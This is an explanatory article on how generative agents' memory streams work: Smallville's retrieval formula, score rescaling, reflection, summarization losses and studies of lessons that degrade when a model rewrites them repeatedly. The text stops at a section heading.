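# Generative agents with memory streams: how recalled memories and earlier thoughts shape what a language-model agent says next

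## What a generative agent is and where the idea came from

A generative agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to imitate a person's behaviour over hours or days. Ordinary software around the model keeps a record of what has happened to the agent, picks a few entries from that record at each moment, and adds them to the text from which the model writes the agent's next thought, action or line of dialogue. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term together with a simulated town of twenty-five such agents. The paper calls the record a memory stream, a time-stamped list, in plain language, of everything the agent has observed, planned and concluded.

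Social simulations still depend on this kind of memory, according to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and game companies were already showing strong interest when Stanford HAI published *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023). Products that don't imitate people now use it too. ChatGPT writes a summary of what it has gathered about each user, which the user can read and correct, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. GitHub's coding assistant now stores memories for individual subscribers unless they opt out, according to *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). A coding agent does tasks and a simulated townsperson converses, so findings about one don't necessarily apply to the other. Much of the strongest recent evidence comes from agents that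 do tasks.

### A model that keeps nothing between calls

A language model takes a stretch of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), written $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the models as memory-less functions, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, because turning a prompt $p$ into an answer $a$ doesn't change the parameters, the numbers fixed during training. A chatbot seems to remember the previous question only because the software around the model (the harness) sends the earlier conversation along with the new question.

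The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. Long prompts need a lot of computation even when they fit, because in the standard design computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. An agent's past can influence it only if the prompt includes that past, but in 2023 the full record of one simulated character did not fit.

Longer context windows have since eased this limit, but Park and colleagues also argued for selecting memories because a full record can distract the model. They asked Isabella, a character who works in a café, what she was passionate about. Given a summary of all her experiences, the model mentioned collaborations, cleanliness and organisation, but given a few selected memories, it described making people feel welcome and planning a Valentine's Day party. This is one example from one model, and it compares selected memories with a summary rather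 than the complete record, so it doesn't show how much selection a model with a far longer window still needs.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's next action or utterance, $I$ is a fixed instruction, $o_t$ is what the agent perceives now, $M$ is the store of all its memories, $m_t$ is the few memories that the software selects for the prompt, and $\theta$ is the frozen parameters. Memory conditioning means making the output depend on $m_t$ in this way. A memory in $M$ that is not selected for $m_t$ has no direct effect on what the agent says at that moment.

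To find memories relevant to the present, the software needs to compare texts by meaning. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b} / (\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|)$. In an example adapted from van Duijn and colleagues, each word has two numbers, which count how often it occurs near "pie" and near "computer". Cherry (442, 2) and strawberry (60, 1) have a similarity of almost exactly 1, while cherry and keyboard (3, 500) have a similarity of about 0.01. Present systems use a neural network to compute a much longer list for a whole sentence, but they can compare these lists in the same way.

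### Smallville

Smallville, the town in the 2023 paper, resembles the video game *The Sims*, with small figures walking among a café, a bar, a park, a school, a dormitory, shops and houses. The researchers described each character in one paragraph of phrases separated by semicolons. John Lin's paragraph has ten phrases, which include that he is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, that his wife Mei is a college professor, that his son Eddy studies music theory, and that he thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The software splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase in John's memory stream, so he starts the simulation with only these ten memories.

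All twenty-five characters ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, because OpenAI still offered programmers access to GPT-4 by invitation only. Simulating two days took several days and cost thousands of dollars. Any leading model of 2026 is far stronger, so some of the errors in Smallville may reflect the limits of the older model.

Since the model handles only text, the software translates in both directions. It turns the map into sentences, so that a stove inside a kitchen becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen". It passes each agent a description of the people and objects within sight, and it turns the agent's written action back into movement on the screen. Users can intervene by the same route. If a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she goes to turn it off. When a user posed as John's inner voice and told him to run against Sam in the local election, John decided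 to stand and shared the news with his wife and son. Whatever text reaches the prompt can steer the agent, wherever it came from. (Park and colleagues add that talk of agents doing things is shorthand and implies no human-like agency.)

Klaus Mueller, a student in the town, shows why such an agent needs more than a good model. When the researchers gave the model Klaus's background and the time of day and asked what he ought to do now, he ate lunch at noon, again at half past twelve, and again at one. Each lunch was a plausible response to its prompt, but together they made the afternoon absurd. With a stored plan, Klaus had one lunch, at Hobbs Cafe with a book, then worked on his research paper in the library at one and took a walk in the park at three.

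### Ancestors with hand-written rules

Agents with separate short-term and long-term memories are some forty years older than Smallville. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces them to production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat in 1972. If the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, the thermostat turns the furnace on. If the temperature is below 32, it calls for repairs and switches on an electric heater. To make a whole agent, a cognitive architecture adds senses, memories and a procedure for choosing which rule to apply.

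The two best-known cognitive architectures are Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the 1980s as a basis for general AI agents, and ACT-R, chiefly the work of the psychologist John Anderson, who wanted to model human thought. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes the structure they share. Working memory holds the present situation and the agent's goals. Procedural memory holds the rules, and on each cycle the contents of working memory determine which single internal action the agent takes. Declarative memory holds long-term facts and experiences, which the agent calls up by placing a cue in working memory. Both architectures also compute an item's base-level activation from how recently and how often the agent has used it, as an estimate of how useful it will be in future. Smallville's recency score is similar but simpler, since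 it counts only the time since the last retrieval.

In ACT-R and Soar, the architecture computes activation, and the agent's own rules can't inspect it or change it directly. In Smallville, the language model rates the importance of each new memory when it is stored. If the model underrates a memory, that can help keep it out of later prompts.

Agents built on Soar flew aircraft in combat-training simulations and acted as opponents in first-person shooters. Programmers had to write many rules for them in advance, and those rules required a world that logical predicates could describe. This limited the agents, because logical predicates can't describe a town full of open-ended conversation.

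The language model replaced those rules. A production rule rewrites one string of symbols as another, and Sumers and colleagues point out that a model does much the same with probabilities attached. Given a prompt $X$, it draws a continuation $Y_i$ with probability $P(Y_i \mid X)$, from a distribution learned from internet text rather than written by hand. Memories became plain sentences instead of logical symbols. The newer agents kept the loop and the division between a small working memory, part of which now becomes the prompt, and a large long-term memory. Sumers and colleagues classify the Smallville agents as accumulating experiences and conclusions but no new procedures, so only the text changes from one day to the next. Errors are harder to trace in these agents than in the thermostat, where anyone can read through the rules and find the faulty one, because no line of code made Klaus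 eat three times.

### From perception to speech and back

Late one afternoon in the simulation, John Lin is home early from work and Eddy is taking a short walk. The game server sends this information to John's agent, and the software stores it in his memory stream as an observation, which is a record of something the agent directly perceived or did. The software then searches the stream for John's relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. It ranks the entries by recency, importance and relevance, and has the model summarize the top ones in a few sentences: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition for his class, and he likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music.

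The search can return John's earlier conclusions and plans as well as his observations. Two or three times a day, the software prompts the model to draw general conclusions from recent records and stores each one as a new memory, called a reflection. One of Klaus's reflections was that he is dedicated to his research. The software also has the model write a plan for each day, starting with five to eight broad items. Further prompts divide these into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes, and the software stores the plan in the stream too.

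The software puts the summary about Eddy into a prompt with a description of John, the time, the new observation and the question of whether John should react. The model's output is that he could ask about the composition. The software then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and uses another prompt to generate his opening line. Eddy's agent processes that line as a new event, retrieving memories before it replies, and the exchange continues until one of the two ends it.

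After a conversation, an agent stores it as a memory like any other. One morning Eddy told his father, John, that he was having fun with a new composition. Soon after Eddy left, his mother, Mei, got up and asked about him, and John told her the news. John's answer drew on a sentence that the same language model had written earlier when it was playing Eddy.

Later systems keep this loop but differ in when they retrieve memories. Hu and colleagues describe some that retrieve them once, when a task begins, and others that do so at every step. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's agents load the most recent memories about a code repository at the start of a session.

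### Coherence and brittleness

An agent is coherent when what it says and does agrees with its own past, character and plans. Klaus's second lunch is incoherent in this sense. Believability is how convincing an observer finds the behaviour, which Park and colleagues measured by having people rank the agents' answers. Someone who sees only the one o'clock lunch has no reason to find it unconvincing. Coherence also differs from accuracy, because an agent that retrieves a false memory and sticks to it all week is still coherent.

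Brittleness is the tendency of behaviour to worsen because of small, irrelevant or faulty changes in what the software stores or recalls. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a comma in a prompt, a different random seed or a change in how the harness manages memory can have a large effect on performance. Luo and colleagues point out that stored records also go out of date without any visible sign. An outdated record may still closely match the present situation in meaning, so the software keeps retrieving it. In OpenAI's example from ChatGPT, a memory that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday is out of date once Sunday arrives.

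Other things equal, when a model follows the memories in its prompt more closely, the agent stays more consistent with its past but does worse if one of those memories is wrong.

Coding agents have a partial remedy for false memories. Copilot's software stores each memory with pointers to the lines of code that support it, and instructs the agent to check those lines before relying on the memory. GitHub reports that when engineers planted false memories in test repositories, the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every case. In ordinary use, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. These results are for agents that do tasks, and the remedy works only if the code is still there to check. A character in Smallville can't check a memory this way, because what Eddy said that morning is recorded only in a memory stream.

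## How the agent chooses which memories to recall

The software around a Smallville agent can fit only a few memories into each prompt, so it chooses them with a simple formula. Each entry in the memory stream contains a sentence of text, the time it was created, and the time the software last retrieved it. Isabella's stream records that she is setting out the pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty. Most of these entries are irrelevant to what Isabella is about to say. Park and colleagues' software scores each entry for recency, importance and relevance, adds the scores, and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring entries.

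### The three scores

The recency score depends on how long ago the software last retrieved the memory. After $h$ hours of game time it is $0.995^h$, which is 1 at the moment of retrieval, 0.89 after a day, and 0.5 after about 138 hours (nearly six days).

Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each memory when the software stores it. The prompt describes 1 as purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 as extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Because the scale measures poignancy rather than usefulness, a shop's closing time would probably get a low rating, even for an agent that needs to buy medicine before the shop shuts. The model also rates each memory only once, before later events can show how useful it is.

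Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of a memory and the embedding of a query, which is a sentence the software writes about the present situation. The software writes queries such as John's two about Eddy by filling names and actions into templates. If a student is discussing with a classmate what to study for a chemistry test, memories about the teacher should score high and memories about breakfast should score low. A badly chosen query can therefore keep a memory from being recalled, just as a low rating can.

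The raw scores have different ranges, so the software rescales each of them across all the memories in the stream. For a score $x$ it computes

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

which gives the lowest memory 0 and the highest 1. This is min-max scaling. (If every memory has the same raw score, the fraction is zero over zero and the programmer has to pick a value. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), which adapts the formula for coding agents, uses 0.5.) The total for memory $i$ is then

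$$\mathrm{score}_i = \alpha_{\mathrm{rec}}\,\tilde{r}_i + \alpha_{\mathrm{imp}}\,\tilde{m}_i + \alpha_{\mathrm{rel}}\,\tilde{s}_i$$

where $r$, $m$ and $s$ are recency, importance and similarity, and Park and colleagues set all three weights $\alpha$ to 1.

The agent scores plans and reflections with the same formula as observations, but most of the memories it recalls seem to be observations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a safety study of agents with memory, examined retrieval logs from a memory of this design and found mostly word-for-word observations and fewer reflections.

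### How an irrelevant memory changes the ranking

Suppose an agent's stream holds three memories, A, B and C. The fourth column below gives their rescaled recency, importance and relevance, in that order. The last column gives the totals after the stream gains a fourth memory, D.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance; similarity | Rescaled scores without D | Total without D | Total with D |
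|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2; 0.20 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 30 | 5; 0.80 | 0.66 + 0.50 + 1 | 2.16 | 2.37 |
| C | 100 | 8; 0.70 | 0 + 1 + 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.44 |
| D | 1,000 | 2; 0.20 | – | – | 0.00 |

Without D, memory B ranks first. Adding D to the stream moves C ahead of B, even though D is old, trivial and irrelevant to the query, and its own total score is 0. B, C and the query haven't changed, but if the prompt has room for only one memory, the agent now bases what it says on C instead of B.

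The rescaling causes this. D has by far the lowest raw recency, so it becomes the new zero of the recency scale and pushes the other three memories close together near the top. B's recency lead over C shrinks from 0.66 to 0.26. C leads B by 0.33 on importance and relevance combined, which was too little to overcome the old recency gap but is enough to overcome the new one.

The other two scales can shift in the same way. A single memory with a rating of 10 reduces the gaps in importance among the rest, and a memory that nearly repeats the query reduces the gaps in relevance. Rescaling can also magnify differences that mean very little. If every similarity in the stream lay between 0.70 and 0.72, the closest memory would still score a full point higher than the furthest. The rescaled score measures a memory's closeness to the query only relative to the other memories, so even a question about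 something the agent has never encountered produces a list of memories that appear relevant.

Rescaling also changes the effect of the published decay factor. With a half-life of 138 hours, raw recency scores vary little in a two-day simulation, and even a memory untouched for all 48 hours keeps a score of 0.79. Rescaling makes that score the bottom of the scale, which lowers a day-old memory from 0.89 to 0.47. In a simulation several months long, the same day-old memory would keep a rescaled score of about 0.89, because some entries would have raw scores close to zero. Two researchers could therefore use identical settings and get agents that forget at quite different rates because one of them ran the simulation for longer.

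Fixed scales avoid the problem. *AURA* (2026), a design for agents that answer users' questions, divides importance by 10, leaves recency and similarity as they are, and weights recency, importance and similarity at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Assuming its time unit is an hour, its formula gives B 0.66 and C 0.64, and adding an unrelated memory such as D changes neither score. The two scores are close enough that a small change in the weights could still reverse their order.

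### Recalled memories become easier to recall

Retrieving a memory resets its last-access time. If the memories are again A, B and C, without D, and the software retrieves only B, then an hour later B has the highest recency of the three, and its total for the same query is 2.50. C's total is still 1.83, so B's lead has doubled from 0.33 to 0.67.

A memory gets this boost even if the software retrieved it by accident or for another purpose, such as preparing a reflection. Over many days, an agent could keep returning to a few subjects, while a memory that narrowly missed selection the first time falls further behind. ACT-R and Soar also rely on past use, but it is a weaker guide here because it partly reflects which memories the formula selected earlier.

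Programmers have widely copied this feature. LangChain, a software library for building agents, has a *time weighted retriever* that adds recency to similarity. According to its documentation, frequently accessed items stay "fresh" and score higher. *EvolveMem* (2026) instead computes recency from a memory's age, which recall does not reset, and lets designers turn recency off.

The definition of "access" also matters. *Measure Before You Manage* examined a coding agent whose software at first counted every inclusion in a prompt as an access. Every item in the prompt therefore got a new access time at each step, whether or not the agent needed it. As a result, a rule meant to drop the least recently used item could drop the oldest one instead. In its adapted version of the Smallville formula, the study updates an item's access time only when the software newly adds it to the prompt.

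### The weights that people actually use

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) reports that the code Park and colleagues released sets all three weights to 1, as their paper does. That report is second-hand, and settings vary widely in later work, so anyone repeating an experiment should read them from the code itself.

The adaptation in *Measure Before You Manage*, for example, weights recency at 0.5, relevance at 3 and importance at 2. Its decay factor is 0.99 for each step the agent takes, so recency halves after 69 steps. If each hour counts as a step, these numbers already put C ahead of B, 4.50 to 4.30, before D arrives. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory*, a re-implementation by outside programmers, gives importance a default weight of only 0.15. LangChain's retriever also reverses the decay setting, so that lower numbers mean slower forgetting.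 Entering the original paper's 0.995 there would make the agent forget almost at once.

A result about "the" Smallville memory may therefore depend on a version that selects memories rather differently. Designers can also set the weights to give a character a temperament. An exercise in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues adds a fourth term for emotional charge, from 0 for a neutral memory to 1 for a strongly positive one, and multiplies it by 1.5 when the memory is negative. With the other settings unchanged, a negative charge of 0.3 would add 0.45 to memory C and lift it above B in the example without D. The language model and the stored text stay the same, but the agent now recalls more negative memories when it speaks.

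Two papers test whether software can learn better settings than a person picks. *CAMeR* (2026) trained a tiny neural network, with 81 parameters, to choose a separate decay factor between 0.80 and 0.99 for each memory, based on the memory's current weight, how often the software had used it and how long ago. The network did not outperform a fixed factor of 0.99, and the paper concludes that it needs more training data. *EvolveMem* has a language model diagnose failures and adjust the settings, which include the number of results, the balance between matching by meaning and by keyword, and the half-life. It can choose different settings for different types of question. That seems sensible, since recency should count for much more when someone asks what Eddy said this morning than when someone asks where he grew up.

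### When retrieval fails in conversation

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of Smallville's two days, and many answers show the formula working. Abigail Chen, an animator, described her acquaintance Rajiv Patel as enthusiastic about projects involving poetry and artwork. When the researchers removed her access to her observations but kept the same language model, she denied any awareness of him.

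The agent Rajiv had heard that Sam Moore was running in the local election, but when the researchers asked him about the election, he replied that he hadn't been following it too closely. His memory stream contained the news, but the search failed to retrieve it. The reply is believable on its own, since many people ignore local elections, so an observer would need to check the memory stream to notice the failure.

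When the researchers asked the agent Tom Moreno about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, he said he wasn't sure there was one. He then added that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening!" The software had retrieved his memory of agreeing to that discussion but not his memory of hearing about the party. It may have missed the second memory because that memory had a low importance rating, had not been retrieved for a long time, or matched the query poorly.

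Whatever the cause, the formula scores each memory separately. It doesn't raise a memory's score for helping to explain another, so the software can recall an appointment but not the event where it will take place. A language model given only the appointment can do little but hedge, and Tom's odd reply is arguably the most honest one his prompt allowed.

Failures like Rajiv's also complicate measurements of the town as a whole. To measure how far news of Sam's candidacy had spread, the researchers asked all twenty-five agents who was running for mayor, and eight knew. The researchers traced each of those eight answers to a conversation in the agent's memory stream, so the agents had not made them up. But an agent that didn't know may never have heard the news, or may have heard it and failed to recall it. The count therefore measures what agents could recall when asked, and the news may have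 spread further.

Testing retrieval separately from the agent's answers can show whether a poor answer came from the search or from how the model used the retrieved memories. In Stanford's *CS 222*, a course on AI agents and simulations, students write the three scoring functions and then interview a fictional Texan property developer called Matthew Jacobs. They submit his answers along with the ten memories the software retrieved for each question. Full marks for retrieval require an 80% match with a reference list, and graders separately mark whether his answers fit the retrieved memories.

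### Searching by words, places and links

The embedding of a whole sentence can lose details such as a name or a street, so many later systems add other kinds of matching. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel with generative agents, keeps recency and importance but also compares the keywords, places and times attached to memories. For two sets of labels $X$ and $Y$, it uses the overlap coefficient, $|X \cap Y| / \min(|X|, |Y|)$. A memory whose only label is a certain bridge gets the maximum score of 1 against a query about that bridge on a Monday morning, because the query's labels include the memory's only label.

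A graph can store the links between memories that Tom's agent lacked. Sheverev and colleagues describe HippoRAG, in which a language model extracts people, things and the relations between them from the text. The people and things become points in a graph, joined by lines for the relations, and the software adds lines between near-synonyms. To answer a query, it starts at the points that the query mentions and computes which other points a random walk along the lines would visit most often if it kept returning to the start. In such a graph, the party would be a point with lines to both the invitation and the planned talk about the election, so a question about the party could lead to both. This works only if the model extracted the party correctly, and many of HippoRAG's remaining errors come from extraction.

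Another graph system, Graphiti, records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. If a user moves from Berlin to Lisbon in March, the software can still find where the user lived in February. The Smallville formula doesn't use such dates. Its recency score depends on when the software last retrieved a memory, so an outdated fact that the software retrieves every day keeps a high recency score.

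These are good arguments for graphs, but graph-based systems scored lower than plain retrieval by embedding in a test that limited how much text each system could return. Sheverev and colleagues tested eight memory and retrieval systems, including their own, Theoria, on questions about scientific papers, with a language model grading the answers out of ten. Graphiti clearly won on the smaller of their two test sets, which had 81 papers and 66 questions, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters for a single query. When the researchers held every system to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti's graph output fell to 5.27, and Cognee, which also builds a graph, scored 5.28. Plain retrieval by embedding scored 7.25, Theoria scored 7.19, and Mem0, which stores short extracted facts, scored 6.97.

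The grading can resolve differences of roughly one point, so the order of the top three means nothing, but the two-point gap between them and the two graph systems is probably real. Graphiti won earlier because of the amount of text it supplied, not because of its graph.

The larger set, with 252 papers and 98 questions, contained many distinctive names for models and other technical items. On this set, Theoria and Mem0 did better than plain retrieval when all three searched by embedding alone. The researchers then added BM25, a decades-old method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. This improved scores more than any other change they tried, and the three systems finished within 0.03 points of each other. These agents were answering research questions rather than holding conversations, but names like "Sam Moore" and "Hobbs Cafe" are distinctive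 too, and word matching would take little effort to try on a character like Rajiv before building a graph.

Retrieval also depends on what the store contains, since deleting a stale entry keeps it out of the prompt. Memory-R1, another system that Sheverev and colleagues describe, learns by trial and error whether to add, update or delete an entry, and is rewarded when later answers are correct. It beat earlier systems after training on only about 152 question-answer pairs.

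A designer can also have a model write a new memory for the current situation instead of copying stored ones. Smallville already does a little of this, as in the summary about Eddy in John's prompt. Such a summary could combine Tom's two memories into one sensible sentence if the search found both. It could also add a detail that no entry contains, whereas a copied entry can only repeat errors already in the stream. Other designers might rank memories by how much each one changes the model's answer, which similarity to the query does not measure.

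### Putting the whole history in the prompt

Context windows of a million tokens or more may make it unnecessary to select memories. If each prompt had contained the agent's entire memory stream, Rajiv's would have included the news about Sam and Tom's would have included the invitation.

The plainest objection to sending the full history every turn is that the model has to process many more tokens in a long conversation. If each turn adds 100 tokens, the model will have processed about 50 million tokens after 1,000 turns, compared with 3 million if the software sends a fixed selection of 3,000 tokens per turn. (Software can reuse some of the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt, which narrows the gap.) Sheverev and colleagues also note that models tend to use the beginning and end of a long prompt well but lose information in the middle, which researchers first reported in models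 from 2023. A full history also mixes outdated facts with current ones, so the model has to work out which are still true.

Their own results nevertheless offer some support for long prompts. Graphiti had the best score on the smaller test set when it could return up to 2.6 million characters, nearly ninety times the later limit, which should not have happened if extra text mostly distracted the model.

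*Measure Before You Manage* compared the two approaches, again with agents that do tasks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. Some kept their full history, while others could keep only a limited amount and used either the adapted Smallville formula or a simpler rule to decide what to keep. The study counted exact repeats of earlier actions, such as opening the same file again, which can be a sign that the agent has lost the result. On the eight tasks that all versions completed, agents with the full history made no exact repeats, agents with the formula averaged 0.75 per task, and agents that dropped the oldest material first averaged 1.1.

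The formula reduced the text that the agents' main calls processed from 2.14 million tokens to 1.21 million. But it needed 285 extra calls to the model for importance ratings, and the typical run took 144 seconds, compared with 132 with the full history. Dropping the oldest material cut the text to 1.15 million tokens and the time to 103 seconds, with no extra calls. The difference in repeats between this rule and the formula could easily be chance, since there were only eight tasks and one run of each. Some repeats are harmless, such as running a test again after an edit, and the study had no valid check of whether the agents fixed the bugs. On this evidence, the formula was not worth the extra calls and time for short coding tasks.

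Using the full history is harder for a character in a simulated town. A bug report and its source files are nearly all about the bug, whereas a townsperson's memory stream consists mostly of mundane observations, such as those about pastries and refrigerators, and keeps growing as long as the simulation runs. Park and colleagues found that retrieval became harder as their agents' memories accumulated. An agent may also fail to use the right fact even when it is available. Sheverev and colleagues cite work in which systems that recalled facts from conversations almost perfectly scored between 40% and 60% when they had to apply the same facts in a task such as navigating a website.

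## How memories become reflections, and what is lost on the way

An agent that recalls only observations tends to favour whatever happened to it most often. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a student in Smallville, which of the people he knew he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he named Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because he had met him most often, though only in passing. Once the software added reflections to his memory stream, Klaus named Maria Lopez instead.

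Some observations showed Klaus spending hours on his research project, and others showed Maria working hard on research in a different field, but no single one showed that they shared an interest. The retrieval formula scores each memory separately, so it couldn't make that connection. With reflection, the model reads several memories together and writes that Klaus and Maria share an interest. The software then stores that sentence where a later search can find it.

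This is one question to one character, and since Klaus is fictional, nobody can check whether Maria is the right answer. Reflection also raised the agents' believability ratings, but a believable conclusion can still leave out or distort what the agent experienced. An agent's memories can be raw, like observations and full task logs, or condensed, like the reflections, summaries, rules and lessons that a model derives from raw memories. Consolidation is the step in which the model writes or rewrites condensed memories.

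### From a hundred records to a few conclusions

The software starts a round of reflection when the importance ratings of an agent's latest events add up to more than 150. Passing that threshold takes 76 events rated 2 but only 19 events rated 8, so an agent reflects sooner on an eventful day.

The software then gives the language model the 100 most recent records in the stream. Klaus's included records that he was reading a book on gentrification, that he was talking with a librarian about his research project, and that a library desk was unoccupied. The software prompts the model to generate the three most salient high-level questions it can answer from these records. The model might generate questions about what topic Klaus is passionate about, or what his relationship with Maria is.

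Each question becomes a query for the retrieval formula. The search covers the whole stream, so it can return an earlier reflection or a memory from well before the last 100 records. The software then numbers the retrieved statements and prompts the model for five insights, each citing its supporting statements by number. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The software stores the sentence in Klaus's stream with pointers to those four memories.

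Reflections can build on other reflections. One of the numbered statements in Klaus's prompt, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, was a reflection from an earlier round. Over time the pointers form trees, with observations at the bottom and more abstract thoughts further up. A mistaken reflection low in a tree can affect everything above it.

Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, describe reflection as two summarizing steps. The model first reduces 100 records to three questions, then answers them with citations. A subject left out of the three questions may get no reflection in that round, even if the stream contains a lot about it. A one-sentence answer also drops most of the detail about when, where and how often something happened.

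The original observations stay in the stream, so information is lost only when a reflection displaces an observation from the prompt. But no step checks that statements 1, 2, 8 and 15 support the conclusion, and Klaus's later prompts can contain the conclusion without any of those statements.

### What a summary leaves out

Early in a long conversation, a user tells a coding assistant, "Please use type hints everywhere." (Type hints are notes in a program that state what kind of data each variable holds.) A summary might record that the user prefers type hints but lose the word "everywhere". In *Fidelity Before Structure*, the source of this example, An (2026) planted similar instructions and facts in artificial conversations and asked about them later. Answers were exactly right 14% of the time when the memory was made of summaries, compared with 91% when the original wording was retrieved.

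An also tested questions about longer, more natural conversations, changing only what the software stored and keeping the search method and answering model the same. On LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between two speakers, the system answered 43.9% of questions correctly from short passages of the original text and 28.0% from facts, decisions and events that a model had extracted. On LongMemEval-S, where each question comes with a history of about 115,000 tokens, it scored 67.4% with the original passages and 45.4% with the extracted information.

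Extraction did much better in one artificial test, passing 81% of the questions compared with about 25% for the passages. Each planted fact in that test fitted one of the extractor's categories, and each question combined several facts. Condensing seems to work when the designer can predict what kind of information will matter, which is difficult in open conversation.

These systems only answered questions about conversations, and they extracted single facts without drawing conclusions from several. Still, An found that storing extracts beside the original passages barely lowered the LoCoMo score, which was 42.5%. Smallville likewise adds its reflections to the observations without replacing them.

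### Lessons that get worse with every update

Many agents that do tasks go further than Smallville's by having a model rewrite their existing lessons after each attempt to account for the new experience. The agent may never see the original log again. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens to such lessons over many updates.

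Their clearest experiment uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The researchers generated puzzles from six ways of selecting objects, such as the largest or those inside a frame, and seven operations, such as recolouring the objects or hollowing them out. The model, GPT-5.4, had to write a program that applied the rule.

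The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They showed it the same puzzles again one at a time, with the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds of this, with the lessons in its prompt, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead drew its lessons from the whole set in one pass, it solved 18. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that the model fails, but the tables show that it solves roughly that share.)

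The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. GPT-5.4's answers vary from run to run, so it would likely miss some of these puzzles on a second try even without memory. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the average was 70.0% for lessons from one pass and 55.8% for lessons updated after every puzzle, a smaller but still substantial gap.

The researchers also ran a broader set of 33 puzzles ten times. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. They had selected these puzzles for success without memory too, so the fairest comparison is between one round and ten. The average fell by nearly 17 points over those nine additional rounds of studying correct solutions, and the standard deviation between runs was only about five points.

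Results on individual puzzles changed before the average did. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten tries. After one round of updates, the lessons had stopped it from solving 11 of them at all. Its average had barely moved, so the lessons must have made it more reliable on the other 22, which it solved about 83% of the time. After ten rounds, it never solved 13, and its success rate on the remaining 20 had dropped to about 64%.

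In one such run, memory held a single lesson after 190 updates. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. With the lesson in its prompt, the model wrote a program that looked for a frame and produced an empty grid, and it failed all ten tests. Without the lesson, the model passed all ten with an eight-line program.

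The same decline appeared in more practical tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 past examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128, which was no better than having no memory. One of its stored routines made it keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything, and deleting that routine raised its success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published memory systems, and each fell from its best score in at least one setting. Long prompts don't explain the decline, since accuracy fell by less than four points when the researchers padded the puzzle prompts with other puzzles to nearly 800,000 tokens.

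The researchers examined whether a stronger model would manage its own memory better. They gave four models full control over their stored lessons, so they could inspect, revise and delete them, and tested each model on 50 puzzles as its memory developed.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
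| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell, but some decline from the peak would appear even if the memory had no effect, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Comparing the last column with the first is safer. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were ten points worse than with no memory, GLM 5.2 was back where it started, and Claude Sonnet 5 was eight points better. (The paper's caption, that every model fell to or below its no-memory level, is wrong for Sonnet 5.) There were only 50 puzzles, so ten points is five puzzles. These results show that a capable model can damage its own memory, but not that it always will.

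### Why the lessons go wrong

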